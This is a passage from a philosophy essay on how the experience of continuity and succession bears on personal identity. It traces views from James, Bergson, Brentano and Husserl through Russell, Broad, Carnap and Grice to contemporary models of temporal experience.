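Memory cannot be the whole answer, though. If an image of do comes to mind while the listener hears re, she has two notes in mind but does not yet know that do came first. In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James (1890) quotes the psychologist Volkmann, who argues that we find the fact that B comes after A in neither A nor B, so a mind that merely exchanged one for the other would never know of it. The listener must have do and re in mind together, and the difficulty is to explain how this is possible without her hearing them as simultaneous.

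### A present with some length

One solution is to deny that the present we experience is an instant, as E. R. Clay (the pen name of E. Robert Kelly) did in *The Alternative* (1882). He wrote that all the notes in a bar of a song seem present to the listener, and that a meteor's whole path seems present to someone watching it. Clay called this stretch of time the "specious present" because he thought we mistake a piece of the recent past for the present, which is really only the boundary between past and future.

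James made the term famous but was much less suspicious of the experience. He thought the durationless instant was the abstraction, something we infer must exist but never experience. He compared the experienced present to a saddle rather than a knife-edge, with a breadth from which we look in two directions. The listener who hears do and re is aware of the whole stretch of time, including its two ends, rather than inferring from the separate notes that time has passed between them. She can distinguish the ends afterwards if she attends to them.

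To find out how long this stretch is, James turned to experiments, many of them from Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory in Leipzig. Wundt had found that people could grasp twelve sounds as one distinct group if they heard them rhythmically at intervals of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, for a total of 3.6 to 6 seconds. His pupil Dietze raised this to forty strokes when hearers grouped them into five eights or eight fives, and from this James calculated a maximum of 12 seconds. For silent intervals, Estel and Mehner found limits from 5 or 6 seconds to 12 or more, apparently depending on practice. At the other extreme, Exner could distinguish two clicks about 1/500 of a second apart, but two sparks side by side had to be 0.044 seconds apart for him to see one follow the other. James concluded that the core of the specious present is "the dozen seconds or less that have just elapsed", with a vague fringe at either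 end.

Twelve seconds seems too long for the specious present. Dietze's hearers had to recognise a repeated group of strokes, and people can do that even if the opening strokes no longer seem present when the last one sounds. When Dietze allowed no grouping beyond pairs, the limit fell to sixteen strokes, or less than five seconds at James's spacing. If rhythm can more than double the result, the experiment was probably measuring short-term memory for patterns as well as the length of the present. James's longest specious present could hold the whole ten-second note, but on shorter estimates the note spans a series of overlapping presents.

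James described a chain of overlapping thoughts. If one thought takes in A to G, the next takes in B to H, and the one after that C to I. He suggested that this happens because brain processes fade gradually, so that older ones overlap with newer ones, and that the amount of overlap determines how much time seems to have passed. He did not claim to know why overlapping processes should produce a feeling of duration.

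James also insisted that hearing a sound as just past differs from recalling it after it has dropped out of the specious present. A creature that could not recall anything could still have a sense of time, limited to the last few seconds, so felt continuity is not a kind of Lockean memory.

James's case of a perfectly steady note shows that he did not treat felt continuity as a judgement. The sensation is as continuous as any sensation can be, he says, but we notice it in separate beats, as if telling ourselves "the same! the same! the same!" So we hear the note continuously but recognise it as the same note only now and then. In the hidden handover from one violinist to another, the listener's sensation would be unbroken, but each of her recognitions after the fifth second would be wrong.

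### Peter and Paul

James treated our sense of being the same person as one more judgement of sameness. In his chapter on the self, he says we can consider this sense "as a feeling, or as a truth". That is, we can explain how a thought comes to judge that certain past thoughts belong to the same self, or ask whether the judgement is right. As a feeling, he thought, it is no more mysterious than the judgement that this pen is the one I used yesterday.

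James's best-known example, from the chapter on the stream of thought, concerns Peter and Paul, who wake up in the same bed. Each connects at once with his own past and never with the other's. Peter may know quite accurately what Paul was thinking as he fell asleep, but he only conceives of those thoughts, whereas he remembers his own with a "warmth and intimacy" that conception lacks. James says that Peter "appropriates" the warm thoughts, meaning that he takes them as his own.

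James tried to explain this warmth by the feeling of our bodies, which we have all the time, and perhaps also the feeling of the activity of thinking. Anything we recall together with these feelings seems to be ours. Continuity also links our past selves to the present one, since the selves of the last few hours seem to melt gradually into it. When both warmth and continuity are missing, we lose the sense of identity. For example, we do not blush at our parents' stories of what we did as infants, because we recall nothing of how it felt and great gaps separate us from those years.

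This explains well why Peter judges as he does, but it may not explain what makes his judgement true. James raised this difficulty himself by comparing warmth to a cattle brand. A rancher at the spring round-up picks out his cattle by their brand, but they are "not his because they are branded"; he branded them because they were his. If warmth is like a brand, it is evidence of ownership, and on the common-sense view there must have been one owner all along, a soul or a pure ego.

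James replied that the owner need not last. A herdsman can bequeath his cattle, and if each heir inherits the moment his predecessor dies, the cattle always have an owner. In the same way, each present thought takes over its predecessor and everything that predecessor had taken over. Kant had used the elastic balls to show that consciousness of identity does not prove the identity of a substance. James used the same example and thought it described everything verifiable about personal identity. He claimed to have shown only that psychology does not need the soul, not that the soul does not exist.

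So James gives a deflationary answer about the fact of sameness as well as the feeling of it. For him, past and present selves are the same in so far as they resemble one another and are continuous, "and no farther". Someone who accepts this holds a modest constitutive reading, on which continuity and warmth make up the only sameness there is.

Even the modest version has a gap. James says that the past selves we recall with warmth are those, and only those, that had this warmth when they occurred. But Paul's last thoughts before sleep also had it for Paul, so something else must explain why Peter's present thought reaches Peter's past and not Paul's. James compares Peter to a buried electrode whose current finds its matching electrode through any amount of earth, which describes the fact without explaining it. If he explains it anywhere, it is in his remark that three states "of the same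 brain", each leaving its mark on the next, could well produce thoughts related in this way. In that case the identity of the brain explains the connection, and the warmth, like the brand, is a sign of that identity.

Jane's copied memory of lightning in Venice raises the same problem, because it could feel warm to her. If appropriating an experience made it hers, the lightning would be part of her past, and she could not be mistaken about it. James allows that she could be, since he says a psychologist might prove a thought wrong about its own yesterday. Inheritance and warmth can also give different results. Reid's general inherits the boy's flogging, because the officer owned it and the general owns the officer's past, but the flogging may have no more warmth for him than a stranger's would.

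James had a stronger argument against Hume. Hume had looked for a real connection among his perceptions and found none, and James thought Hume had asked for too much. He held that the likeness and continuity of our thoughts are as real as their differences, and that both appear to the thought that surveys them. He suspected that people see thoughts as separate because they confuse thoughts with the things they are about. When a clap of thunder ends a silence, we hear the thunder as breaking the silence, so our awareness of the silence carries over into hearing the thunder. The abrupt change no more breaks the stream of thought than a joint breaks a stem of bamboo. This answers Hume only if a present thought can take in earlier ones, and James acknowledged that he was assuming such thoughts without explaining them.

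### Bergson: moments that cannot be counted

James described thought as a stream, but he still labelled successive thoughts A, B and C and drew a diagram of them. Henri Bergson had argued in *Time and Free Will* (1889) that any such diagram misrepresents what it describes.

Bergson's argument starts from counting. To count fifty sheep, we have to treat them as identical units but also keep them apart, or they would merge into one. We have to hold on to the earlier ones while we add the later ones. A moment of time cannot last until we add the next one to it, so Bergson thinks that when we count the strokes of a bell, we set them side by side in an imagined space. We can count material things directly because they really are side by side, but we can count states of consciousness only after replacing them with symbols laid out in space.

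Bergson argues that when we simply live through our experience, its moments permeate one another like the notes of a tune, rather than lying side by side. He offers some evidence for this. If a player dwells too long on one note, we notice because the quality of the whole phrase changes, not because of the note's length. And when the ticking of a pendulum makes us drowsy, the ticks work together through their rhythm. If the last tick alone made us drowsy, the first would have had the same effect. Bergson calls this kind of succession pure duration and describes it as "succession without distinction".

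To ask whether x is the same as y, we must have picked out x and y. According to Bergson, doing this to our own states already puts them into space. He takes the case of a slight stimulation that continues until we can hardly bear it. If we insist that the sensation is the same throughout, we are thinking of its cause, which does stay the same in space. The sensation has been changing, because each moment of it has absorbed those before. Similarly, "the same note" would be about the string and the bow. A listener's hearing of the note has no separate third and seventh seconds that could be the same or different.

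If Bergson is right, it is hard to build identity out of overlapping experiences. Such an account links experiences in a chain, and Bergson uses the image of a chain whose parts touch without penetrating one another to describe the spatial picture he rejects. He could say instead that a stretch of duration is undivided from the start, so nothing has to join its parts. That would remove the problem of unity within one life, but it would not explain why the listener and her neighbour have separate durations, which we do seem able to count as two.

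Bergson's argument from space also looks weak. He says that to put states in order, we must have them before us as simultaneous and distinct, and therefore side by side. But a musician can pick out three simultaneous notes in a chord without placing them anywhere. She can tell things apart in thought by their pitch, and perhaps also by their order. Constant change doesn't settle anything about numerical identity either, since the violinist's note changed throughout as it swelled and was still one note. Bergson may be right that no state of mind ever comes back exactly as it was, but that shows only that a person's states are never qualitatively identical.

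### Brentano: the past as something imagined

Franz Brentano took a different approach to the paradox, keeping the idea that we perceive only what is present and asking what the mind adds. He never published the theory, which Husserl learned by attending his lectures. It survives mainly because Husserl (1928) began *Vorlesungen zur Phänomenologie des inneren Zeitbewußtseins*, the lectures on the consciousness of internal time, by criticising it.

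Brentano thought that, by a law without exceptions, a memory-like presentation attaches directly to each perception. He called this original association. When the note *do* stops, the listener's sensation of it stops too, but her imagination at once produces a presentation with nearly the same content and the added feature of being past. More presentations follow, each of *do* as a little further past. When *re* sounds, she has a sensation of *re* together with an imagined *do* that seems just past, so she does not hear a chord.

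"Past" does not work here like "loud" or "high". A loud note is a note, but a past note is not a note that exists, much as a former king is not a king. Brentano said that such words modify what they apply to, instead of adding a further property. He drew the consequence that we do not really perceive succession at all. We believe that we hear a melody because the imagined notes are so fresh and lively. He later changed his mind about where to locate the difference, and put it in the way we present an object and no longer in the object presented. (His late view that the boundaries of continuous things can coincide belongs to the theory of ordinary objects.)

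On Brentano's early view, experienced continuity would be weak evidence that something remains the same thing over time, since the listener hears only an instant of the note and imagines the rest. Husserl found a more basic fault in this view, which is that the imagined note, with its feature of pastness, is in her mind now. If everything she has to go on is present, it is hard to see how one more present feature could make her aware of something past.

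### Husserl: three notes, step by step

Edmund Husserl gave his lectures on time in Göttingen in the winter of 1904 to 1905 and kept revising the analysis for years. His assistant Edith Stein prepared the text, and Martin Heidegger published it in 1928 with "only the slightest acknowledgment" of her work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl*. Husserl set aside all assumptions about objective time and described time as it appears, rather than asking how the clock time of an event relates to the time it seems to take.

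Husserl's theory was at first close to Brentano's. Zahavi (2010) explains in *Inner (Time-)Consciousness* that Husserl supposed several contents are in the mind at once, and that we apprehend one of them as now and others as past or to come. Husserl then raised against this theory the same objection he had made to Brentano's, asking how contents that exist together could make anyone aware of succession. His mature account drops the present contents apprehended as past and relies instead on different ways of being aware.

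While *do* is sounding, the listener has a primal impression of it, which is her awareness of the phase that is sounding now. This impression always comes with a protention, a more or less definite anticipation of what is about to happen. If she knows the scale, she anticipates *re*. If she doesn't, she still anticipates that the sound will go on or stop, so she can be surprised.

When re begins, the listener has a primal impression of re and a retention of do. Retention is a direct awareness of do as having just been. It is neither a faint sound of do continuing in her mind nor a recollection of it. Zahavi compares this to watching a pedestrian cross the street. We see him as having come from the places he has just passed through, without seeing him in all those places at once or trailed by ghostly images, and without having to stop and remember where he was. Husserl thus separates being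 aware now from being aware of something that is now. The retention belongs to the listener's present awareness, although the note she retains is past.

When mi begins, she has a primal impression of mi and a retention of re. She heard re as following do and retains it that way, so her retention of re includes a retention of her earlier retention of do. Each further note adds a level of nesting. This explains how she can be aware that the notes came in a certain order, and not just that they are all past. The three steps are a simplification, because each note lasts for some time and the nesting is continuous.

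As the tune goes on, *do* sinks further into the past but keeps its place relative to the other notes, just before *re*. Husserl distinguishes how far past the note appears, which changes, from the note itself and its place in time, which do not. Each primal impression fixes a new place in time, and retention preserves it. Husserl can therefore explain what makes two phases of a steady note distinct, a question Bergson did not think arose. The third and seventh seconds of the note may sound exactly alike, but they are two phases because the listener was first aware of them in different primal impressions. Later she can recall the tune as often as she likes and return to the very same *do*. Husserl thought that we need this ability to form the idea of a single objective time.

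Each moment of hearing thus joins the present phase of a note to the phases that have just gone, and the listener hears them all as phases of one lasting note. Husserl says that consciousness "constitutes" the lasting note. He mostly means that this is how a lasting note comes to appear to someone, though the word is easily confused with the constitutive reading. His example is looking at a piece of chalk, closing one's eyes and opening them again. We have two perceptions, separate in time, yet we say that we saw the same chalk twice. Hume used much the same case to expose a mistake, while Husserl uses it to describe what it is to take an object as lasting, without asking whether we are right. In the hidden handover, the listener's impressions and retentions would be just as they are when one violinist plays, so Husserl's analysis explains why she hears a single note but leaves open whether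 there was one.

### A flow aware of itself

The listener is aware of her hearing as well as of the notes. Husserl explained this by giving retention two directions, which Mackie, in *Husserl on Internal Time-Consciousness*, calls vertical and horizontal intentionality, where intentionality is the property of being about something. When mi begins, her retention is about both the note re and the phase of consciousness in which she heard it, which itself retained the phase in which she heard do. Through this second direction, her hearing appears to her as one continuous flow. This description does not mention a person, and it is roughly the thin account of continuity that a defender of the constitutive reading was looking for.

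Explaining how we hear a tune risks a regress. Hearing three notes takes time, so the hearing has successive phases. But a succession of phases is not yet an awareness of succession, so something has to unite them. If a second consciousness does this by observing the first, it also has successive phases, which a third must unite. This never ends, and no one hears the tune at any level. In 1904 Husserl still believed that awareness of a duration must itself have duration, which is the assumption that starts the regress.

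Brentano had faced a similar problem in his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). If a person who hears a tone is aware of hearing it, and this awareness is a further mental act, then she needs a third act to be aware of the second. Brentano answered that there is only one act, which is primarily about the tone and secondarily about itself.

Husserl's answer extends this idea to a flow of consciousness. Hoerl (2013), in *Husserl, the Absolute Flow, and Temporal Experience*, finds two claims in it. The first is that the flow appears to itself. Each phase retains the one before, so the flow needs no second flow to unite or survey it. Husserl admitted that it might at first seem shocking, even absurd, to say that a flow of consciousness produces its own unity. The second claim is that temporal words do not apply to the flow. The notes and the acts of hearing them occur in succession,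 but the consciousness in which they appear as earlier and later is not another process in time, so there is no further succession to unite.

The claim that the flow appears to itself has an obvious gap. A phase appears when the next phase retains it, so the newest phase has not yet appeared. Husserl accepted that what appears and what makes it appear cannot coincide completely. James had made the same point when he wrote that the present thought is "never an object in its own hands", and agreed with Shadworth Hodgson that the present moment of consciousness is the darkest of all. But if the newest phase were wholly unconscious, hearing would become conscious only when it was over. Husserl denied this, arguing that nobody could retain an experience that was not conscious in the first place. The newest phase must therefore be conscious as it happens, without being an object for anything.

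Zahavi builds his interpretation on this point. He holds that to have an experience is already to be tacitly, pre-reflectively aware of it, and that reflection picks out something we were already aware of. According to his *Inner Time-Consciousness and Pre-reflective Self-awareness*, the prevalent view has been that Husserl missed this because he modelled all awareness on the awareness of objects. Some passages in Husserl's manuscripts of 1917 and 1918 do treat experiences as objects for a deeper consciousness. On that reading the regress seems to return, since we can ask how the deeper consciousness is itself conscious. Zahavi's interpretation gives Husserl a better answer to the regress, whether or not Husserl always held it.

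It also seems to remove the need to say that temporal words do not apply to the flow. If every phase is conscious in itself and retains its predecessor, no observer has to unite the phases, even if they follow one another in ordinary time. Placing the flow outside time also creates a serious problem. Husserl says that since nothing in the flow changes, it makes no sense to speak of something in it that endures. Such a flow could not be the same at one time as at another, so it could not give the listener an identity over time by having one itself. Hoerl offers a milder interpretation, on which the nature of what the listener experiences at one time depends on what she experiences at other times. He also doubts that Husserl gave good reasons to prefer his account to one on which experience simply stretches over time, and suspects that Husserl was really motivated by idealism about time. Husserl's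 account is the model for what philosophers now call retentional theories, most of which omit his idealism.

Husserl also held that a retention is possible only if a corresponding primal impression came before it, which would greatly strengthen the evidential reading. If so, a listener who retains the note do cannot be wrong that there was an earlier hearing of do. But suppose that the machine in Parfit's example scans the listener in the middle of re and builds a replica on Mars that wakes up as mi begins. The replica will seem to hear mi as following re, although it has never heard re. Husserl would have to say either that it only seems to retain re or that it retains someone else's impression. If it only seems to, then no listener can tell from the inside whether she is retaining or only seeming to, so the guarantee is of no use to her. If it retains someone else's impression, then retention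 can pass from one person to another, and an unbroken chain of retentions is not enough to make one listener.

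## Building selves and things out of overlapping experiences, 1914 to 1979

Husserl could describe hearing as a flow in which each phase retains the last, without saying whose flow it was, but he did not use the flow to define the listener. Several philosophers trained in the new mathematical logic tried to define selves in terms of experiences, using a method called logical construction.

The average household is a simple logical construction, because we can replace any statement about it, such as that it has 2.4 members, with a statement about real households. Bertrand Russell and others hoped to treat instants, wallpaper and selves the same way. They would start with experiences and a relation between them, define a lasting thing as a series or class of experiences that stand in that relation, and restate claims about the thing as claims about the series or class. The definition would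 not mention a lasting owner of the experiences. If this worked for the listener, a defender of the constitutive reading could use only relations between her experiences to explain what makes her one listener.

### Instants and wallpaper

Until 1913 Russell thought of time as absolute, but in 1914, according to *Russell’s Second Philosophy of Time (1899–1913)*, he stopped taking instants as given and began to define them. He argued that nobody experiences an instant, because whatever we experience lasts for a while, and that we experience events as overlapping or as one before the other. He thought Kant was wrong to credit the mind with this order. If a villain in an adventure story counts "one, two" and lightning then strikes, the hero experiences the order of these events as directly as he sees the villain's revolver.

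Suppose the violinist's note lasts from 0 to 10 seconds, a cough from 4 to 6 and the creak of a seat from 5 to 7. All three are happening only between 5 and 6 seconds, so they fix a time more exactly than the note alone. Each further event that overlaps all the others can narrow it again. Russell defines an instant as a group of events in which every two overlap and which includes every event that overlaps all its members. One instant is earlier than another if some event in the first group ends before some event in the second begins. Any two different instants are ordered in this way, because if every event in one group overlapped every event in the other, each group would already include the other's members and they would be the same instant.

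To ensure there is always another instant between any two, Russell had to assume that no event stops just before another begins. In the hidden handover, the two violinists' sounds would have to share at least one instant. He was not sure this assumption was acceptable.

In *The World of Physics and the World of Sense*, a lecture from the same year, Russell gave a similar account of things. When wallpaper fades over several years, we can check only that certain colours appear in a certain pattern and change according to some law. He called it "a piece of gratuitous metaphysics" to add a constant wallpaper that "has" the colours. We can instead define the wallpaper as the series of its appearances.

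Russell denied that resemblance determines which appearances belong to the same thing, because twins may look exactly alike. He also rejected continuity as the test, for two reasons. When we look away from a thing, we assume that it passed through intermediate states because we already take it to be the same thing, so those states cannot be our reason for doing so. And we can pass by imperceptible steps from one drop of the sea to another, though they are two drops. He therefore relied on causal laws and concluded, "Things are those series of aspects which obey the laws of physics." He gave observed continuity a smaller role, since a sudden break while we are watching usually means there are two things, though explosions are an exception.

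So in Russell's theory of ordinary objects, experienced continuity is mostly evidence of identity. The laws of sound connect the first five seconds of the note with one bow and the last five with another, however smooth the change sounds. But Russell had to assume that there is only one way to group appearances into series that obey the laws of physics, and he admitted that this would be very hard to prove. If there were two ways, what counts as the same thing would depend on which one we chose.

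### Links and chains

Experienced continuity is more likely to ground the identity of selves than that of things. In "On the Experience of Time" (1915), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Russell pointed out that belonging to the same present is not transitive, which is why hearing a long note requires a chain of overlapping experiences. Having the same owner is transitive, so it cannot be the same relation as belonging to the same present, but we can use the latter to define a transitive relation.

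Let C(x, y) mean that experiences x and y are co-conscious, which is to say that someone has them together, either at a time or within one specious present. (Whether the word "someone" is harmless is a question for later.) Then x and y belong to one stream if and only if there is a finite series of experiences e₀, e₁, …, eₙ such that

- e₀ is x and eₙ is y, and
- C(eᵢ, eᵢ₊₁) holds for every i from 0 to n − 1.

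Logicians call the new relation the ancestral of C, because "ancestor" is defined from "parent" in the same way. Your ancestors are the people you can reach in a finite number of steps from child to parent.

Suppose that the listener's specious present lasts 0.7 seconds and that she hears three notes of negligible length, *do* at 0 seconds, *re* at 0.5 and *mi* at 1.0. She hears *do* and *re* together, and *re* and *mi* together, because the notes in each pair are only 0.5 seconds apart. *Do* and *mi* are a full second apart, so she does not hear them together, but they still belong to one stream because *re* links them. Without *re* or any other experience in between, they would not be linked. In practice, the pressure of the seat or the hum of the hall would probably link them.

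A ten-second note needs at least fifteen links with the same specious present, since fourteen cover only 9.8 seconds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, the philosopher John Foster later suggested that a series of experiences might be dense, with another experience between any two. That would not affect the definition, because we can pick finitely many experiences from a dense series, each within 0.7 seconds of the next.

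The chain relation is transitive, because a series from x to y and a series from y to z together form a series from x to z. It is also symmetric, because co-consciousness is. It therefore sorts experiences into streams, with no experience in more than one. The relation "belongs to the same person as" ought to behave this way too. But chains can branch, which is a problem for anyone who uses them as a criterion of survival.

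### How one present joins the next

The chain relation leaves open how neighbouring presents overlap. C. D. Broad gave the first detailed account in *Scientific Thought* (1923). He begins with momentary acts of sensing, each of which takes in a stretch of time ending at the moment of the act. If two acts are closer together than the length of the specious present, they share part of what they take in. The shared part is as long as the specious present minus the time between the acts. In the example, the act at 0.5 seconds takes in *do* and *re*, the act at 1.0 takes in *re* and *mi*, and they share 0.2 seconds, which include *re*. Broad's basic relation between acts is the sensing of a common part.

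Broad used this account to explain why we can see the second hand of a watch moving but can only tell that the hour hand has moved. The second hand looks different at the two ends of one specious present, so we sense the difference directly. The hour hand moves too little in that time, so we have to compare what we see with what we remember.

Broad claims that we sense only how the earlier half of one short stretch joins the later half, and that we conceive "by analogy" how stretches too far apart to sense together are joined in nature. By his definition, no single sensum (the item we directly sense, such as a patch of colour or a sound) lasts longer than a specious present. The ten-second note is therefore a series of sensa, and Broad says it is partly a matter of definition how much they may differ and still count as the history of one thing. If the listener's own identity depended on links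 of this kind, she would not feel it as a whole either.

Broad's account also seems to imply that she hears *re* again and again, since every act between 0.5 and 1.2 seconds takes it in. Michael Tye answers that she can hear a sound at several times without hearing it as occurring several times. In *Broad's Accounts of Temporal Experience*, Rashbrook (2012) defends Broad against many of his critics but finds a problem in combining Broad's claim that the stretches we sense overlap with his claim that what a moment of experience is like does not depend on its being part of a longer experience.

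Foster's 1979 account avoids the repetition, because the listener hears *re* only once. He held that hearing *do* followed by *re* itself takes time, as does hearing *re* followed by *mi*, and that the two experiences share a part. The hearing of *re* in the first is numerically the same event as the hearing of *re* in the second. This sharing of a part is his basic relation. Foster called the arrangement a "double overlap", because the experiences overlap as well as the sounds.

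This account relies on identity only in that it counts a short event shared by two overlapping experiences as one event, much as two terraced houses share one wall. It does not assume that a person lasts from *do* to *mi*.

### Links made of memory

Rudolf Carnap and H. P. Grice used memory as the link instead. Carnap published *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (*The Logical Structure of the World*), usually called the *Aufbau*, in 1928. His basic elements are elementary experiences, each a momentary cross-section of the whole stream of experience, including everything seen, heard and felt at once. His only basic relation is recollection of similarity. It holds between two elementary experiences when comparing a memory of the earlier one with the later one shows that they are alike in some respect.

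Suppose the listener sees a blue light above the stage, closes her eyes, opens them and recognises the blue. Carnap's basic elements are experiences without parts, so he cannot define the blue as a part of both experiences. He defines qualities as classes of experiences that resemble one another, using a procedure he called quasi-analysis. The blue in that region of her visual field is the class of experiences that we would ordinarily say contain it. Each resemblance links a recollected experience to a later one, so chains of these links give a provisional time order.

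Carnap wanted definitions that would let him translate every scientific statement into this vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that a translated sentence contains only basic predicates, variables and logical vocabulary. But Carnap required a translation to preserve only a statement's truth value, not necessarily its meaning. Constructing an object from others requires only an "infallible and always present indicator" of it in terms of them. So even a complete construction of the listener would not establish the constitutive reading. It could indicate without fail that she is the same person, as a fingerprint might, while something else explains why she is.

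Grice's "Personal Identity" (1941) builds persons out of total temporary states. Each state is "composed of all the experiences any one person is having at a given time", as quoted by The Grice Club (2020), a blog about his work. Two states are linked when the later one contains, or would contain under certain conditions, a memory of an experience in the earlier one. A person is a series of states linked in this way, with no group of them cut off from the rest. This makes Reid's general the same person as the boy, as Parfit's later chains of memory also do.

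Both kinds of memory link can span a night's sleep, unlike a link of under a second, but they leave out the felt passage of one moment into the next. In *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness*, Wiggins says that attempts to explain continuity of consciousness by memory and then build persons out of the result failed.

### Does the subject come back?

*Circularity objection* (1999), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, points out that Butler's charge of circularity would certainly be a problem for anyone trying to show that lasting persons are made of more basic things.

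Yet several of these accounts refer to a subject of experience. In 1915 Russell still analysed a sensation as a subject's acquaintance with an object. Broad's 1923 diagram shows the successive acts of one observer, so it explains how an observer's experience is continuous but does not construct the observer. Grice's definition of a total temporary state refers to "any one person".

In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), Broad separated the unity of a mind at a time from its unity through time. He pointed out that someone could believe that each total state of a mind has a pure ego, an owner that is not itself an event, and still hold that no ego lasts from one state to the next. Relations between the states would then unite the mind through time. Grice can likewise mention the person who has several experiences at once without harming his account, as long as he does not assume that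 the same person exists later.

To join states across time, however, the relation has to connect the listener's hearing of *do* with her own hearing of *re* and not with her neighbour's. If "co-conscious" means "belonging to one lasting subject", the definition is circular. A defender can reply that we understand what it is to hear *re* following *do* before we ask how many subjects there are, and that there are two listeners because the neighbour's hearing does not join hers in this way. This seems a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't yet show that the chain explains why the experiences belong to one subject, because perhaps *do* and *re* can join only when one subject hears both.

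Broad saw this gap clearly. If four points, A, B, C and D, are arranged so that the angles ABD and ACD are equal, and B and C are on the same side of the line AD, the points lie on a circle and there is a centre at the same distance from all of them. Someone could measure the angles without suspecting that there was a centre. In the same way, Broad thought, the relations we observe among mental events might entail a centre that we do not observe. Someone might define a stream perfectly in terms of co-consciousness, and the stream might still have an owner. (Foster himself later defended an immaterial self.)

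He also rejected the common complaint that the word "I" would refer to nothing if experiences had no owner. Even without an owner, certain experiences are related in a certain way, and "I" could stand for that fact. His opponents would have to prove that "I" refers to a particular existing thing. But such a fact does not grow older or listen to music, so on this theory "I heard the note begin" has to be a claim about the experiences in the series.

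Grice's account has more trouble with the subject, because of the words "would contain". He needs them because a listener absorbed in the sixth second of the note may not be remembering anything, though she would remember the first second if someone asked her. Her total temporary state is just the set of experiences she has at the time, so adding a memory would make it a different state. The listener, or her brain, could remain the same in both cases. Grice could say that, if someone had asked, a state including the memory would have occurred in place of the actual one. He would still have to explain why it would have replaced her state and not another listener's, and the obvious explanation is that the same brain would have produced it. Experience would then ground her identity only together with a lasting physical thing.

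Grice did consider an objection based on the brain. Suppose a memory is caused by a trace in the brain together with some present stimulus. A clever surgeon might produce the same trace in someone who never had the experience, and she would remember something that never happened. In his reply, transcribed on another blog, Villa Speranza (2026), Grice separates two meanings of "might". If it means only that the surgeon's success involves no contradiction, the conclusion does not follow. Rain could logically fall without wetting the ground, and rain does wet the ground, but we cannot infer that wet ground might be dry. If "might" means that the laws of nature allow the surgeon to succeed, Grice thought that nobody could have any evidence for it.

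His second answer depends on what surgeons can do. A safer answer is that the patient only seems to remember, but then the links between states depend on where an apparent memory came from as well as on what it is like to have it. Parfit later faced the same difficulty over memories with the right kind of cause.

Carnap's basic relation, recollection of similarity, raises a similar suspicion because it seems to involve a subject who remembers, as Riccio (2019) observes in *Il ruolo della memoria nella Costruzione logica del mondo di Carnap (1928)*. Friedman, in *Epistemology in the Aufbau*, quotes Carnap's statement that the basic elements, which are elementary experiences, "belong to only one subject". Carnap replied that what is given has no subject at the outset. On his account, we call elementary experiences "mine" only after we have constructed both the self and other people, at a much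 higher level of the system. He constructs the self as the class of elementary experiences.

This reply works for the definitions, because none of them contains the word "I". But Carnap needs less from his relation than Grice does, because he starts with one person's experiences and never has to separate them from anyone else's. If he had started with everyone's experiences mixed together, he would have had to use recollection of similarity to sort them into streams, and to explain why nobody recollects an experience that someone else had.

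In *Self-Knowledge and Self-Identity* (1963), Sydney Shoemaker raised a further doubt, about how we know that an experience is our own. He thought he had a conclusive argument that we do not base our first-person statements on perceiving a self, and that it worked equally well against the bundle theory's account of self-knowledge. A listener who says "I hear *re*" does not first check that the hearing is linked to certain other experiences. This counts against the chain as an account of how she knows that the experience is hers, but the chain could still be what makes the experience hers.

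### From a private stream to a public note

Even if the definitions don't mention the subject, one person's experiences seem a poor basis for objects that everyone shares. Russell therefore drew on many private worlds, defining a physical thing at a given moment as the set of all its appearances from different points of view, including calculated appearances where nobody is looking. On this definition, how the note appears to the man in the front row counts as much as how it appears to the listener, so her impression that it never changed does not settle how many notes there were.

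Carnap began with only one stream of experience, but thought he could still reach "an intersubjective, objective world" (translation quoted in *Carnap's Aufbau rehabilitated*, 2003). He planned to construct physical things first, then other people's bodies, and then their experiences, though he worked out only the lower levels formally. He would then match the world constructed for one person with the world constructed for another. Their sensations might differ completely, but the pattern of relations could be the same, and he held that scientific statements are objective because they concern this structure. He compared it to a railway map that shows only which stations are connected. With enough connections, someone could identify every station from its place in the network alone.

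In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to a similar view of Russell's. If any relation may count, we can find a given structure in any collection with enough things in it, so knowing the structure tells us little more than how many things there are. Carnap saw this problem and restricted the relations to natural ones that people can experience. That makes the structure informative again, but only by relying on experience to determine which relations count.

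Applied to the listener, the structural claim is that a finite series of experiences, each co-conscious with the next, connects her hearing of *do* to her hearing of *mi*. This can be objectively true of her stream even though nobody else can inspect the links. But it is informative about her only if co-consciousness is a real relation between experiences, because anyone could draw up a list of pairs that connected her hearing of *do* to her neighbour's hearing of *mi*.

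## How succession is experienced: rival models and evidence, 1984 to 2026

A chain of co-conscious experiences can make the listener the same listener over time only if each experience is joined to the next. Whether they are joined depends on how she experiences one thing following another. Suppose that on her way home from the concert she watches a traffic light turn from red to green. She seems to see the light change, rather than infer the change from having seen red and then green.

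Philosophers now usually choose among three models of what happens when a person sees a light change from red to green. On the cinematic model, she has a rapid series of very brief experiences, first of a red light and then of a green one, and none of them is an experience of change. On the retentional model, she has a single brief experience, just after the change, which presents the light as having been red and now being green. On the extensional model, her experience of the change takes time, perhaps half a second, and she sees red in the earlier part of it and green in the later part.

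### Miller's two principles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two principles that Izchak Miller formulated in 1984. Miller thought they had shaped the whole debate, sometimes without anyone noticing. The principle of presentational concurrence is that presenting something to the mind takes exactly as long as the thing itself lasts. If a light shows red for a fifth of a second and then green for a fifth of a second, a viewer's experience of this lasts two fifths of a second. The principle of simultaneous awareness is that no series of awarenesses, however close together, can by itself amount to an awareness of succession. To experience the green as following the red, the viewer must be aware of both at one moment.

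Anyone who accepts both principles has to deny that she perceives the change from a period of red to a period of green. The change takes time, so by the first principle her perception of it takes the same time. But by the second, she perceives all of it at a single moment, which contradicts the first result.

The retentional model preserves simultaneous awareness but not concurrence, because on this model a brief experience presents a longer stretch of time. The extensional model does the reverse. The cinematic model can preserve both because, on this model, someone who sees red and then green does not perceive the change. Each snapshot lasts as long as what it presents, and if she is aware that red came first, it is because she remembers red while she sees green. Reid had reached the same conclusion two centuries earlier.

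Concurrence sounds like common sense, but simultaneous awareness needs an argument. The usual argument is that something must bring red and green together, or a person who sees one after the other would be no better off than the ten people who took turns listening at the door. This shows that red and green must belong to one experience, but not that the experience has to fit into a moment. The psychologist William Stern seems to have been right when he replied in 1897 that contents can belong to one conscious whole without being simultaneous, and called the opposite assumption a dogma.

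### Snapshots: resemblance and causation
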